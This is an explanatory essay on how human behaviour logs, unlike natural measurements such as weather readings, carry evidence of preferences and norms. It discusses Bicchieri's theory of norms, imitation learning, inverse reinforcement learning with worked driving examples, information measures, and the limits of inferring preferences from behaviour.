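# Human behaviour data and natural measurements as carriers of human norms

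## Records of choices and records of nature

Machine learning systems learn from many kinds of data besides text. Some data record human actions, such as driving a car, guiding a robot arm, clicking through a website or playing a game. Other data come from instruments that measure nature, such as barometers, telescopes and seismometers. The difference affects whether an AI system can pick up human wishes and rules in training, because it can learn them only from data they influenced. Many datasets contain both kinds of data.

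Two rows of real data illustrate the contrast. The car row comes from a log that olivercameron (2016) posted on GitHub, and its coordinates put the car in Silicon Valley. The weather row comes from a station on the roof of the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry in Jena, Germany, and appears in an online forecasting exercise, *Temperature Forecasting (Supplementary Notebook)*.

| Car log | Value | Weather station | Value |
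|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.000000 | Air pressure | 996.52 mbar |
| Brake | 0.213535 | Wind speed | 1.03 m/s |
| Throttle | 0.149950 | Wind direction | 152.3° |
| Steering angle | 0.024435 | Temperature | −8.02 °C |

The car log gives no units, but comparing its rows helps to interpret the values. The brake value is near 0.147 when the car is moving, which is probably the reading for an untouched pedal, so 0.214 suggests that the driver was braking. The names of the attached camera images appear to contain timestamps. If they do, another row follows 28 seconds later, with the car some 35 metres away, the brake back at 0.147, the throttle at 0.308 and the speed at 10.15. The driver stopped, waited and drove on, and the reason may have been a red light, a queue or a pedestrian. A learning system would get very little from one such row, but with millions of them and the accompanying camera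 images, it could work out what drivers stop for, how long they will wait and how much room they leave.

The weather row was recorded in Jena at ten past midnight on 1 January 2009, when much of the city was presumably awake and celebrating. The pressure was 996.52 millibars, and ten minutes later it was 996.57. From enough rows like this one, a learning system could learn how pressure, wind and temperature vary together and forecast them, but it would learn nothing about what people in Jena were hoping for that night.

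### A test for telling them apart

One question separates the two rows: would these values have been different if people had wanted something else?

A car's readings can change when the driver wants something different. Colorado State University's *Interpreting the CAN data for a 2010 Toyota Camry* describes an attempt by engineers to decode the messages on a car's internal network, during which the driver gave the throttle pedal a quick pulse to leave a recognisable spike in the record. Ordinary driving rarely offers such a clear comparison. The AEGIS Big Data Project's *Automotive CAN bus data* comes closer than most, because three people drove the same vehicle in Austria while a logger took readings 20 times a second. But traffic also changes from trip to trip, so a difference between two drivers' readings need not reflect a difference in what they wanted.

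Driving data can also reflect what people other than the driver want. Varisteas, Frank and Robinet recorded about eight hours of driving on a commercial bus between Luxembourg and France, including the speed, the steering angle and the positions of both pedals. The driver decided how gently the bus braked, but whoever planned the route mostly decided where it went.

The air pressure values recorded in Jena would have been the same whatever people wanted. *Documentation of the Weather Station* (Kolle, 2008) describes how the readings are made. A barometer near the top of a ten-metre mast responds to the air, a data logger scans all the sensors every 10 seconds and stores an average every 10 minutes, and software converts voltages into ordinary units and checks whether the results are plausible. People chose the instruments, the mast and the interval, and if the institute had wanted something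 else, the table might have had different columns or not existed at all. But the test concerns the values that a barometer on that roof would record at a given minute, not the decision to collect them.

The temperature column is not strictly free of human wants, because people burn fuel for heat and transport, and over decades this has warmed the air. The test therefore has degrees. A learner can infer almost nothing about what people want from a small temperature shift that combines the decisions of billions of people, but it can link a press of a brake pedal to one person at one moment. A formal measure of this difference is the number of bits by which a dataset reduces uncertainty about what people want. For sorting data into kinds, a rough yes or no is usually enough.

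The Jena station also records data that depend on both nature and human choices. Besides the barometer, it has a gas analyser for carbon dioxide and, halfway up the mast, a webcam that faces the city centre and takes two pictures every ten minutes. The pictures show clouds, which would have been there whatever people wanted, as well as lit windows and parked vans, which depend on people's choices. The two influences are harder to separate in the carbon dioxide reading because it is a single number, and the air that reaches the roof has passed over soil and plants as well as exhaust pipes and boilers. If the whole city had stayed at home one morning, part of the reading would have changed, but it is impossible to tell which part from the reading alone.

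Under the test, a behaviour record is data whose values people set by their choices, such as steering inputs, clicks or game moves. A natural measurement is data whose values a physical process set, such as air pressure, starlight or ground motion. Mixed data contain both kinds of value. The terms apply to individual values before whole files. In the Silicon Valley log, the brake and steering columns are a behaviour record, but each row also points to a camera image, which records daylight that nobody chose.

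### Preference, norm and regularity

Knowing that people's choices set a value does not explain why they chose as they did. To explain that, we need to distinguish preferences, regularities and norms. A preference is what a person wants, shown in how they rank their options. A regularity is something people usually do, whether or not anyone thinks they ought to. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and think they ought to follow.

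This way of understanding norms comes mainly from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In *The Grammar of Society*, she argues that a norm must be more than a pattern many people repeat, because otherwise a shared standard of fairness would be no different from the habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. She brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority.

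What makes the difference, on her account, is a particular set of beliefs and wants. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, names three parts:

1. Empirical expectations: people believe that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group conforms to the rule.
2. Normative expectations: people believe that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks they ought to conform, and may punish them if they do not.
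3. Conditional preference: people prefer to conform on condition that they hold both of these expectations.

A convention needs less than a norm. In her example of driving on the right, it is enough to expect that everyone else will do it, since a driver who wants to arrive alive will then do the same. Norms apply where an individual's interests conflict with the group's. She illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does best by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Telling a player that her partner always cooperates only makes cheating more tempting. Once a norm of cooperation exists, the payoffs change, because cheating now brings disapproval or worse, and cooperating becomes the best reply to someone who cooperates. The new game has two stable outcomes, one in which both players follow the norm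 and one in which neither does. So the same people, with the same conditional preferences, could leave a record full of cooperation or a record with none, depending on what they expected of each other.

People can also follow norms they dislike. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members privately dislike a rule, see everyone else obeying it, conclude that the others approve, and keep quiet. A record of such a group's behaviour would show the norm quite accurately but give a wrong idea of what its members want.

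Habit, preference and norm can also produce identical data. Suppose three drivers on a busy road each slow down at a junction to let in a car waiting on a side street. A commuter does it from habit: she has slowed there every working day for years and no longer notices. A pensioner does it because he enjoys letting people in. A courier is late and would much rather keep going, but he believes that drivers in this town let each other in and think everyone should, and he doesn't want to be the exception. For all three, the log shows the brake value rising, the speed dropping and the throttle opening again a few seconds later. The combined log of many such drivers would show that cars regularly slow down at this junction, but not which drivers do so from habit, preference or a norm.

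Only a change in the situation can separate the explanations. If the side street is empty, the commuter still brakes and the other two do not. If the pensioner and the courier move to a city where nobody gives way, the pensioner goes on letting cars in and the courier stops. Bicchieri similarly imagines asking a habitually truthful person whether he would stay truthful among systematic liars. He may never have thought about it, and his answer would reveal whether his honesty depended on other people's. A log can be used to answer such a question only if it happens to include the right situation. Ten years of data from that one junction, with a car always waiting and the local custom unchanged, would not distinguish the courier from the pensioner any better than one afternoon did.

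### Two ways of learning from a record

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of data, and an algorithm compares the prediction with what did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that a similar prediction would be slightly better. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. A language model predicts the next fragment of text. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, points out that after this stage a language model outputs exactly what it predicts, so predicting human writing and imitating it are the same thing. Weather prediction can take the same form. The *Temperature Forecasting (Supplementary Notebook)* exercise, on a far smaller scale and with a much simpler program than a language model, uses 240 hourly temperatures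 from Jena to predict the next one, with an average error of about half a degree. Over a full day ahead the error is 2.1 degrees, against 3.2 for repeating the last known temperature. A program that gets better at this task has learned about cold fronts and the time of sunrise, but the data contain no people for it to imitate.

Imitation learning trains a system to do what the people in the data did, whatever their reasons. The system receives what a person could see at some moment and produces an action, which the training procedure corrects towards the action the person took. Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* (2025) announced a dataset built for this purpose, which pairs camera images with steering, pedal and gear data from 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities. Instructors drove some of the trips and learners drove the rest. Yaak treats the instructors' driving as optimal and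 the learners' as flawed, as when one learner steers jerkily to keep clear of an oncoming truck. That judgement depends on who was driving and on what counts as good driving, and the steering angles contain neither piece of information. A system trained on all the trips without labels separating instructors from learners would copy the jerky steering as well as the smooth turns. The raw logs also lacked any description of what the driver was trying to do, so Yaak added instructions afterwards using maps and a language model.

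Researchers disagree about how much the kind of training data matters for AI safety. Some, including Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose in their essay "AI is easy to control", expect it to be fairly easy to align language models, or make them act as people intend, partly because these models learn from human writing. Critics ask how far that expectation would hold for a system that learns from something else. Byrnes, who is thinking more of different training methods than of different data, asked Pope and Belrose to state that their essay would not apply to powerful AI trained in a meaningfully different way from the language models of the time.

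## How a recorded choice becomes evidence of a preference

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people wanted from their actions, whereas imitation learning only copies the actions. It looks for the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour. A reward function is a formula that gives each state or action a number for how much a person wants it. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had separately arrived at nearly the same mathematics, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An economist might use this mathematics to infer from car purchases how much buyers mind a tax, and an engineer might use it to infer from driving logs how much room drivers like to leave.

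### From wanting to doing

A state is the situation at one moment, such as a car doing 30 kilometres an hour with a pedestrian at the kerb ahead. An action is something the person can do in that state, and the choice set contains all the available actions. The reward function gives each of them a number. The model then needs a rule that connects those numbers to behaviour.

The simplest rule would be that people always take the option with the highest reward. But then no reward function could explain a driver who yields at a crossing on Monday and drives on in the same situation on Tuesday, unless the two options were worth exactly the same to him. Most researchers therefore assume a noisily rational chooser, who usually takes the better option and sometimes a worse one:

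P(option | reward function) = exp(β × reward of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over every option in the choice set

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The noise parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person makes fewer mistakes. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it also makes the probability of each option depend on everything else the person could have done. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of molecules has the same form, and economists call it the logit.

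There are several ways to justify the noise. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from a person who settles for good enough, so their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice would fit that description, and the Boltzmann formula is the one that adds no further assumptions. Economists tend to suppose that the person chooses perfectly but sees things the observer does not. On that view, the driver who went through on Tuesday may have seen the pedestrian wave him on. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists studies that used the model to explain how people bet and look at adverts, so the model has some empirical support as well as being convenient. It fits less well when people's errors follow a pattern. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the model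 cannot explain someone's behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from that behaviour.

Given the formula, Bayes' rule turns a choice into evidence:

P(reward function | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is what the learner believed beforehand, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". With only two candidate reward functions, odds are easier to work with. The learner multiplies its earlier odds by the ratio of the observed choice's probabilities under the two candidates. If both candidates make the choice equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

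### A driver at a crossing

Suppose a driver approaches a pedestrian waiting to cross. Yielding takes time, which reduces the driver's reward by 1 unit. A driver who cares about pedestrians gains 2 units from yielding, and an indifferent driver gains nothing. Driving on gives either driver a reward of 0, and the noise parameter is 1.

| | Caring driver | Indifferent driver |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for yielding | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
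| Reward for driving on | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of yielding | 2.72 ÷ 3.72 = 0.73 | 0.37 ÷ 1.37 = 0.27 |

If the driver yields, the odds that he cares go up by a factor of 0.73 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.7. If he drives on, they go down by the same factor. One yield is weak evidence, since an indifferent driver also yields about a quarter of the time. But each yield multiplies the odds again, so five in a row raise them by a factor of about 148.

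These figures depend heavily on β. A learner that assumed β = 3 would treat each yield as 20-to-1 evidence, and two yields would make it more confident than five should. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating how rational people are is particularly harmful, and that estimating β from the data helps avoid this.

Multiplying is also valid only if the five yields were separate decisions. The logger in the car driven by the three Austrian drivers took 20 readings a second, so a three-second stop at a crossing would fill 60 rows. A learner that treated each row as a separate decision to yield would shift its odds by a factor of about 10²⁶ from a single stop.

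Some observations don't change the odds. A barometer on a nearby roof gives the same reading whether or not the driver cares about pedestrians, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 when a driver stops at the crossing because there are stationary cars in front of him and behind him. His choice set has only one option, so the formula gives that option a probability of 1 under either reward function. In the speed and brake columns, however, his stop may look exactly like a courteous yield.

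### Demonstrations, corrections and off switches

Choosing between two options at a crossing is a simple case. People who work with robots also show them how to do a task, push their arms aside and switch them off in a panic, and researchers used to learn from each of these with a different method. Jeon and colleagues treat them all as the same kind of choice. To interpret a behaviour as evidence, they ask what else the person could have done, and what each option would have meant for the robot's movements. The second question matters because the reward function applies to trajectories, or whole courses of movement, and a push or a button press is not a trajectory. They call the rule that translates options into trajectories a grounding function.

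| Behaviour | Choice set | What the grounding function gives |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory the person picks |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | If pressed, the movement so far and then standing still; if not, the rest of the planned trajectory |

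Once the options are trajectories, the Boltzmann formula applies to all four. Pressing the off switch then counts as an unprompted comparison, in which the person preferred the robot standing still from now on to whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues extend the approach to spoken instructions, praise and punishment, and the state in which people leave a room.

They illustrate the differences with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person prefers a path around the rug to one over it, and both reach the goal, the choice rules out every reward function on which walking on the rug is good, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more, because the person could also have shown paths that missed the goal or grazed the edge of the rug, and didn't. In their simulations, demonstrations were most useful early on, when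 the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for settling the details.

The choice set can also include kinds of feedback that the person did not use. In another simulation, the person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off, and every possible correction would have taken the robot through lava. Switching it off was therefore stronger evidence that lava is bad than it would have been if the person had no way to correct the path. A robot that took this into account estimated the reward better when the simulated person chose sensibly between the two kinds of feedback. When the person chose between them at random, a robot that assumed a sensible choice did worse.

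Jeon and colleagues distinguish between feedback that people give on purpose and information that they leak while doing something else. Driving logs contain almost entirely leaked information. In a comparison, the experimenter sets the two options, but whoever analyses a driving log has to guess what the driver's options were. How the analyst counts those options also affects the strength of the evidence. If the analyst lists driving on at 30 kilometres an hour and driving on at 31 as separate options, each worth 0, the probabilities of yielding fall to 0.58 and 0.16, and one yield becomes evidence of 3.7 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1, even though nothing about the driver has changed.

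### Counting the evidence in bits

Preference information, the number of bits by which a dataset reduces uncertainty about what people want, is the mutual information between the data D and the reward function R:

I(R; D) = H(R) − H(R | D)

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. H(R) is the uncertainty about the reward function before seeing the data, and H(R | D) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. An even chance between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, so a learner with no idea whether the driver cares starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The learner puts the chance that he cares at 73% if he yields and 27% if he drives on, and either result leaves 0.84 bits. Observing his choice therefore removes about 0.16 bits of uncertainty, while the barometer reading and the boxed-in stop remove none.

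Five observations provide about 0.55 bits on average, which is less than five times 0.16 because their information partly overlaps. If all five are yields, a sixth observation should add only about 0.004 bits on average. No number of observations of this driver can provide more than 1 bit on this question, because there was only 1 bit to learn.

The amount of preference information in data depends little on how varied or unpredictable the data are. Mutual information is symmetrical, so it also equals H(D) − H(D | R), which is how hard the data are to predict minus how hard they would still be to predict for someone who knew the reward function. Ten years of air pressure readings in Jena are hard to predict, but knowing what the residents wanted would not make them any easier, so the mutual information is zero. Human choices can also lack preference information. At β = 0 the driver chooses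 as if by tossing a coin, so each choice has a full bit of entropy but reveals nothing about the driver's preferences. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when people compare options without looking at them closely, their answers can have high entropy but contain arbitrarily little information about what they would want on reflection. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that when a robot can choose its questions, the best ones are those the person can answer easily but whose answers the robot cannot predict.

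The size of a dataset limits how much information it can contain about what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that a reward function an AI system builds from choice data cannot contain more bits about the true reward than the data took to store. It argues that safe behaviour would need an impractically large number of bits. Whether or not that is right, a large dataset can contain much less information about what people want than its size allows. A recording that shows one driver's attitude to pedestrians can fill a hard disk, but that attitude is a very small part of what people want.

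Below that limit, the strength of a record as evidence depends first on the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will conclude that she prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts. In their simulations, wrong assumptions about the choice set were sometimes harmless on average. The worst errors came when the person had only bad options and the robot assumed she had good ones. A simulated person with two poor routes through lava picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared that route with shorter and safer ones that she never had, and inferred that she wanted to walk a long way through lava. A learner that mistook five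 boxed-in stops for yields would make a milder version of this error, assigning odds of 148 to 1 that the driver was kind when the driver was only stuck in a queue.

Choices also depend on what the person knew. A driver who never saw the pedestrian drives on whether or not he cares about pedestrians, so a learner that knows he was looking elsewhere can't infer from this whether he cares. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The route also leads to a noodle shop, which is closed. If the walker believed the shop was open, her route suggests that she may have wanted noodles. If she didn't, the route is no evidence of how much she likes them. A learner that ignores what someone knew can't always make up for it by adjusting the reward function. *Estimating cognitive biases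 with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) constructed a driving scenario in which a simulated driver paid attention to only part of the scene, and none of the reward functions that the researchers fitted could adequately capture the driver's behaviour.

Variety of situations matters more than the number of rows, for the same reason that ten years of data from one junction could not distinguish the courier from the pensioner. Suppose a driver yields either because he cares about pedestrians or because he fears a fine, and every crossing in the log has a police camera. Even a million rows provide no information about which motive he has. At the first crossing without a camera, the probabilities of the two motives become 0.73 and 0.27, so that one observation provides 0.16 bits. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues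 (2026) make the general point that in a single environment, some parts of a reward function are impossible to estimate however many demonstrations the learner collects. Earlier work had found that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to estimate those parts. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose which environment to see next, and it learned an equally good reward function from up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods needed. Someone working with an existing log cannot make that choice. Behaviour alone cannot fully determine a reward function, but a varied record narrows the possibilities much further than a monotonous one.

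People who choose badly can reveal more about their preferences than people who choose well. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic with four different reward functions, so a learner could gain at most 2 bits about which one a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and watching them gave less than 0.01 bits. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, and watching the drivers gave about 1 bit. Similarly, at the crossing, a driver who gains 2 from yielding and a driver who gains 5 would both yield every time if they were perfectly rational, and nobody could tell them apart. With β = 1, the first yields 73% of the time and the second 98%, so a learner can distinguish them by how often they fail to yield.

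The benefit disappears if the learner is wrong about the kind of errors people make. Chan and colleagues found that treating short-sighted people as if their errors were random could produce worse estimates than ignoring their behaviour. All the people in the study were simulated, because a real person's true reward function isn't known and so can't be used to check the estimates.

Measurements of nature can help a learner interpret a behaviour record, even though they contain no preference information of their own. The distance to a pedestrian, the ice on the road and the cars in front are all part of the state, and without them a learner cannot tell whether a driver was yielding, skidding or stuck in traffic. Brake data may be nearly useless on its own for judging whether the driver cares, but quite useful when combined with camera images.

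### From data to conduct

A system can learn to drive from the caring driver's log in two ways. Through imitation, it would learn to yield 73% of the time, as he did, without needing to represent anything like caring. Through inverse reinforcement learning, it would infer that he probably wanted to yield but did not always do so. If it then acted on the inferred reward, it would yield every time. But if the inference were wrong, it would pursue the wrong goal just as consistently, whereas an imitator would at least still behave like some driver in the data.

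The case for inferring goals is strongest when circumstances change, because a goal can carry over to a new environment, while copied behaviour fits the one in which the system learned it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Driving was an early candidate because it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one aim off against another, as Abbeel and Ng observed in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

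Rawat and Rust also describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Danish records contain little evidence of how people behave under a low tax, so a system that imitated Danish car buyers would have little to copy. The researchers instead estimated what buyers wanted and used that to calculate how buyers would respond to other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. But where the records lack variety, a forecast like this depends on the assumed model of choice, so it deserves less confidence than one about a tax that Danes have already lived with.

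Both methods need data about actions. When a system predicts that a driver in this situation would press the brake to 0.2, a car can carry out that prediction as an instruction if engineers connect the output to the pedal. A system can also use a predicted action only as a forecast, as a self-driving car does when it predicts what the van in front will do. A system can't carry out a prediction that the air pressure will be 996.6 millibars at ten past one, and the prediction doesn't specify what anyone should do. To act on it, the system needs a goal from somewhere else. A harbour master who expects a gale at six will want every boat in by five, but a smuggler with the same forecast may decide to set out at six because he has a different goal.

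## What behaviour without words leaves undecided

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a formula that links what people want to what they do, such as the Boltzmann model. A different formula would lead to different conclusions about the same log. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner cannot work out both the right formula and the right reward function from behaviour alone, however much data it has.

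### One driver, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes skill, bias and habit. The planner outputs a policy, which lists what the person would do in every possible state. The learner has to recover the reward function and the planner from this policy. They generously assume that the learner already has the whole policy and an exact model of the environment, so more data could not help.

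"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner, meaning a rule that maps reward functions to policies, turns that reward function into that policy. The proof simply chooses a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward function is. So if the learner assumes nothing about the planner, behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

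Suppose a driver yields to every pedestrian except when his phone lights up, and then he drives past. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | What the driver wants | How he turns it into driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To let pedestrians cross | Competently, except when his phone distracts him |
| Perfect planner | Exactly what he does: 1 for the action he takes in each state, 0 for any other | He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
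| Perverse planner | Anything but what he does: −1 for the action he takes, 0 for any other | He always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing: 0 for every action | He follows a fixed script, whatever he wants |

All four explanations predict the same driving in every state, so no observation changes the odds between them. But they imply very different actions for a system that is supposed to help the driver. If he is a perfect planner, he meant to drive past those pedestrians, and the system should help him do it again. If he is indifferent, the system has no reason to act. In the reverse of the sensible explanation, the driver wants to keep pedestrians waiting but plans so badly that he succeeds only when his phone distracts him.

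Other ambiguities in reward functions are less serious. Doubling every number in a reward function does not change which options a person prefers. When a learner cannot tell whether a driver cares about pedestrians or fears a fine, watching the driver at a crossing without a police camera can help. But new situations cannot separate the four explanations, because each already covers every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that when a system does not know the reward function, whatever it does could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

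### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than a program for the policy itself. The explanations with perfect, perverse and indifferent planners come very close to that minimum. Each consists of the program for the policy and a short extra instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does". The mirror image of the sensible explanation is only two minus signs longer than the original.

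The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. In an experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy does not contain the answers to such questions, and people disagree about them. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

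Other measures of simplicity don't seem to solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three odd planners in the table, but still admit a driver who is indifferent on weekdays and a perfect planner at weekends. Someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0, but they would first have to decide which explanation is sensible.

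Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. One such assumption, made by the Boltzmann model, is that people choose what they want more often than what they don't. This excludes the perverse planner, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider the model too strong because it treats systematic biases as random noise. A more modest assumption might be that a driver who brakes hard and raises a hand in apology has just made a mistake.

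Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out what others want every day. Someone who sees a driver brake for a child, for example, does not seriously consider that the driver is trying to hit the child and failing. Their theorem applies to people too, so if people understand each other, and often agree, they must share assumptions that go beyond what they have observed. The theorem is therefore compatible with machines learning what people want, provided that the machines get those assumptions from somewhere. A table of pedal positions won't supply them, though text might supply some.

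The ambiguity also arises in less contrived cases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house who calls her opponent's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because very few hands could beat hers. Or she may be attracted to her opponent and want to flatter him by letting him win, and his confident manner has convinced her that he has one of those few hands. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows his cards would probably show which outcome she wants, but only because observers already assume a great deal about how people think. Observers could also examine her brain to see whether she is calculating from the cards or from his manner, but they would need to know what the signals in her brain represent.

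Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning, describe a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking would predict his behaviour well in many circumstances, yet most people would not want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. Some researchers propose giving more weight to choices people make after careful thought. That may be wise, but it is another normative assumption, and behaviour logs rarely record how carefully people thought.

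A system that only imitates people can avoid much of this problem, because all four explanations of the driver predict the same behaviour and it does not have to choose between them. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise observe that whether the inferred reward is the true one matters little if the aim is to copy someone. But the imitator will also copy the driver's habit of passing pedestrians when his phone lights up, and it has no way of knowing that this was a mistake. Real logs also cover only some of the situations a policy applies to. If the phone was on the dashboard on every recorded trip, the sensible explanation at least suggests what the driver would do without it, but the imitator has no example to copy.

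### Actions, information and plans

Even with reasonable assumptions about how people plan, a learner can misunderstand people's situation. Steinhardt and Evans identify three common sources of error: the person's available actions, information, and long-term plans. For example, a learner that is wrong about the available actions may mistake a driver stuck in a queue for a courteous one.

Errors about information are harder to detect, because a record of what people did rarely includes what they knew. Someone who takes a medicine that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong packet, or may want the side effects. If someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, a learner that assumes perfect memory might infer that resetting passwords is the goal. The same problem arises with artificial agents. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats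 an AI agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from its behaviour.

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate errors about plans with a small calculation about a simulated person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work takes 1 unit from her score, and finishing adds a reward, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice puts it off until the ninth day and then does it.

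By the sixth day, a learner that assumed Alice was rational apart from random noise had become very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she then did the task, the learner inferred that her behaviour had been mostly noise, and after nine days of observation its estimate of the reward was roughly back where it had started. A second learner, which allowed that Alice might give extra weight to immediate costs and so always prefer to work tomorrow, never became confident that she didn't care about the task.

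Choosing between explanations by how well they predict behaviour can favour the wrong one. Suppose someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that attributes the work to enjoyment will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that correctly attributes it to the goal could predict all 100, but if it has the plan slightly wrong and misjudges two days, it scores only 98%. This matters if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the learner that scored 99% will predict that the person ignores it and keeps doing the dull work.

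Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more clues. Someone studying for an exam revises certain chapters and stops when the exam is over, which would be odd if they simply enjoyed revising. They reply that better explanations do not always make better predictions, and note that language models with explicit grammatical trees had predicted text less well than models without them. Later language models learned to handle long, complicated sentences without built-in trees, so training on prediction can eventually capture a good deal of structure, although a learner can capture a long-term plan only if its data cover the plan.

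Many datasets contain short records of many people rather than long records of a few. If support for a candidate rises by 2 points between two polls of different people, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Companies such as Google and Facebook follow the same users for years, but mostly online. Their records might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam, the pass mark or the internship that followed. People's habits also change as they learn. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier research on modelling human error assumed that a person's policy, or way of choosing actions, stays the same, which would be a poor description of someone taking driving lessons.

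All of this assumes that the learner knows what the person did. A car log makes that fairly easy, because it records pedal and steering data separately from the camera images. Video does not separate states from actions. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a film of two pilots in a cockpit. The film may jump forward in time, the instruments may be out of view, and an important action may be only a nudge of the controls or a nod. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, it isn't clear whether the blow is a choice. A program that labels actions in video will have to label it one way or the other. The learner then relies on an assumption it cannot check, because the film does not record what happened in the pilot's mind before he struck.

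### How small errors grow

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does. The learner may get no warning that its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that a wrong model of how people decide still produces a well-defined reward function, but not necessarily the person's own.

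Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate if the learner has unlimited data. A model that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates none. The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong value for its noise parameter β. If that is the learner's only error, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the rewards. A wrong β can still make a learner overconfident when it has seen only a few choices.

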